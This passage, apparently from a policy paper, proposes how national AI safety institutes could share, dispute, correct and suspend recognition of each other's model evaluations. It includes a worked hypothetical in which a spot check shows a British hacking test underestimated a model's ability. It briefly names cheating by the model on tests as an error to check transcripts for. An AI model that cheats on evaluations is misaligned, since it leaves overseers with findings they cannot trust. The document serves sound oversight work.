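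Collecting societies use standard codes to explain their larger corrections to payments. An institute could similarly classify an error as a wrong version, faulty software, weak elicitation, a grading mistake or cheating by the model. It would have to alert every partner that relied on the result, so it would need a list of them. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Paris signatories want rapid alerts about AI incidents, and the same channels could carry warnings about faulty tests. Institutes may hesitate to admit embarrassing mistakes, so an institute should be suspended for hiding an error but not normally for reporting one.

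Unlike a dispute over royalties, a dispute over a test usually involves no money to award. The institutes need to find out why their results differ. They could first exchange logs, then ask two evaluators from other institutes to examine them. The evaluators could recommend a correction, but each country could still draw its own conclusion. Finding neutral evaluators with the right security clearances would be difficult, especially in a dispute between the United States and one of its allies.

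A partner should be able to suspend recognition for one type of test and keep the rest. If the British institute's elicitation in hacking tests proved weak, Canada could still accept its biology tests. The suspension would end once the British institute corrected the fault and passed a new check. Canada might be reluctant to suspend a partner that supplies much of its information. Automatic suspension for a few clear failures, such as refusing to provide agreed logs, would make the decision less personal.

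Finally, each partner needs the right to retest a model or reject a report. Retesting an AI model requires access to it, so the developer's consent must cover that access. Developers may object that unlimited retesting defeats the purpose of recognition. The agreement could let a partner run one small spot check per version without giving a reason, and require a written reason for anything larger. A partner that rejects a report should explain why, although it could keep the details secret on grounds of national security. Governments might abuse that exception, but they would probably not sign without it.

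### When a spot check contradicts the first test

Suppose an American developer gives a hypothetical model, Heron 2, to the British institute and agrees to let it share the report with its Canadian counterpart. The model gets one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30. The British institute reports that it found no sign that the model could break into a well-protected network by itself. The Canadian institute reviews the file, accepts the finding and advises its government that power companies need no extra protection for now.

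Two months later, the developer retrains the model and tells the British institute, which tells the Canadian institute within two working days. Because the weights have changed, the finding becomes provisional. The Canadian institute draws 20 of the 100 tasks at random and runs them on the new version with its own prompts and tools. The new version solves 13 of these tasks, compared with 6 for the old version in Britain.

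Eight tasks have changed from failure to success, and one from success to failure. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Something has probably changed, but both the model and the testing setup are different. To separate the two, the institutes run both versions with both setups:

| | Old version | New version |
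|---|---|---|
| British prompts and tools | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Canadian prompts and tools | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The update made little difference. The Canadian setup revealed an ability that the old version already had, so the British finding was probably too reassuring from the start. If the old version had solved 6 tasks with either setup and the new version had solved 13, the British finding would have been sound but out of date.

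The agreement would give each party its own duties, with deadlines counted from the spot check:

| Deadline | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Canada | Send the results to the British institute and the developer, and warn its own government |
| Next day | British institute | Mark the finding as disputed and alert every partner that relied on it |
| Day 3 | Developer | Restore access to the old version |
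| Day 10 | Both institutes | Finish the four-way comparison and read the transcripts for signs of cheating |
| Day 14 | British institute | Correct the finding, state the cause and list other models it tested with the same setup |
| Day 14 | Both institutes | Call in two outside evaluators if they still disagree |
| Day 30 | Canada | Decide whether to suspend recognition of British hacking tests |

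Canada can advise power companies to take precautions before the comparison is finished, and withdraw the advice if the alarm proves false. The British institute's list of other models matters too, because the same weak setup may have produced other reassuring findings. Japan may have accepted one of them without a spot check.

The institutes cannot force the developer to strengthen its safeguards or, in Britain, to restore the old version. Without the old version, they could compare their setups on the new one, but they could not be sure what went wrong in the first test. The agreement should then withdraw recognition from the reassuring finding and let the Canadian result stand, which would give a developer that wanted to clear its model a reason to restore access.
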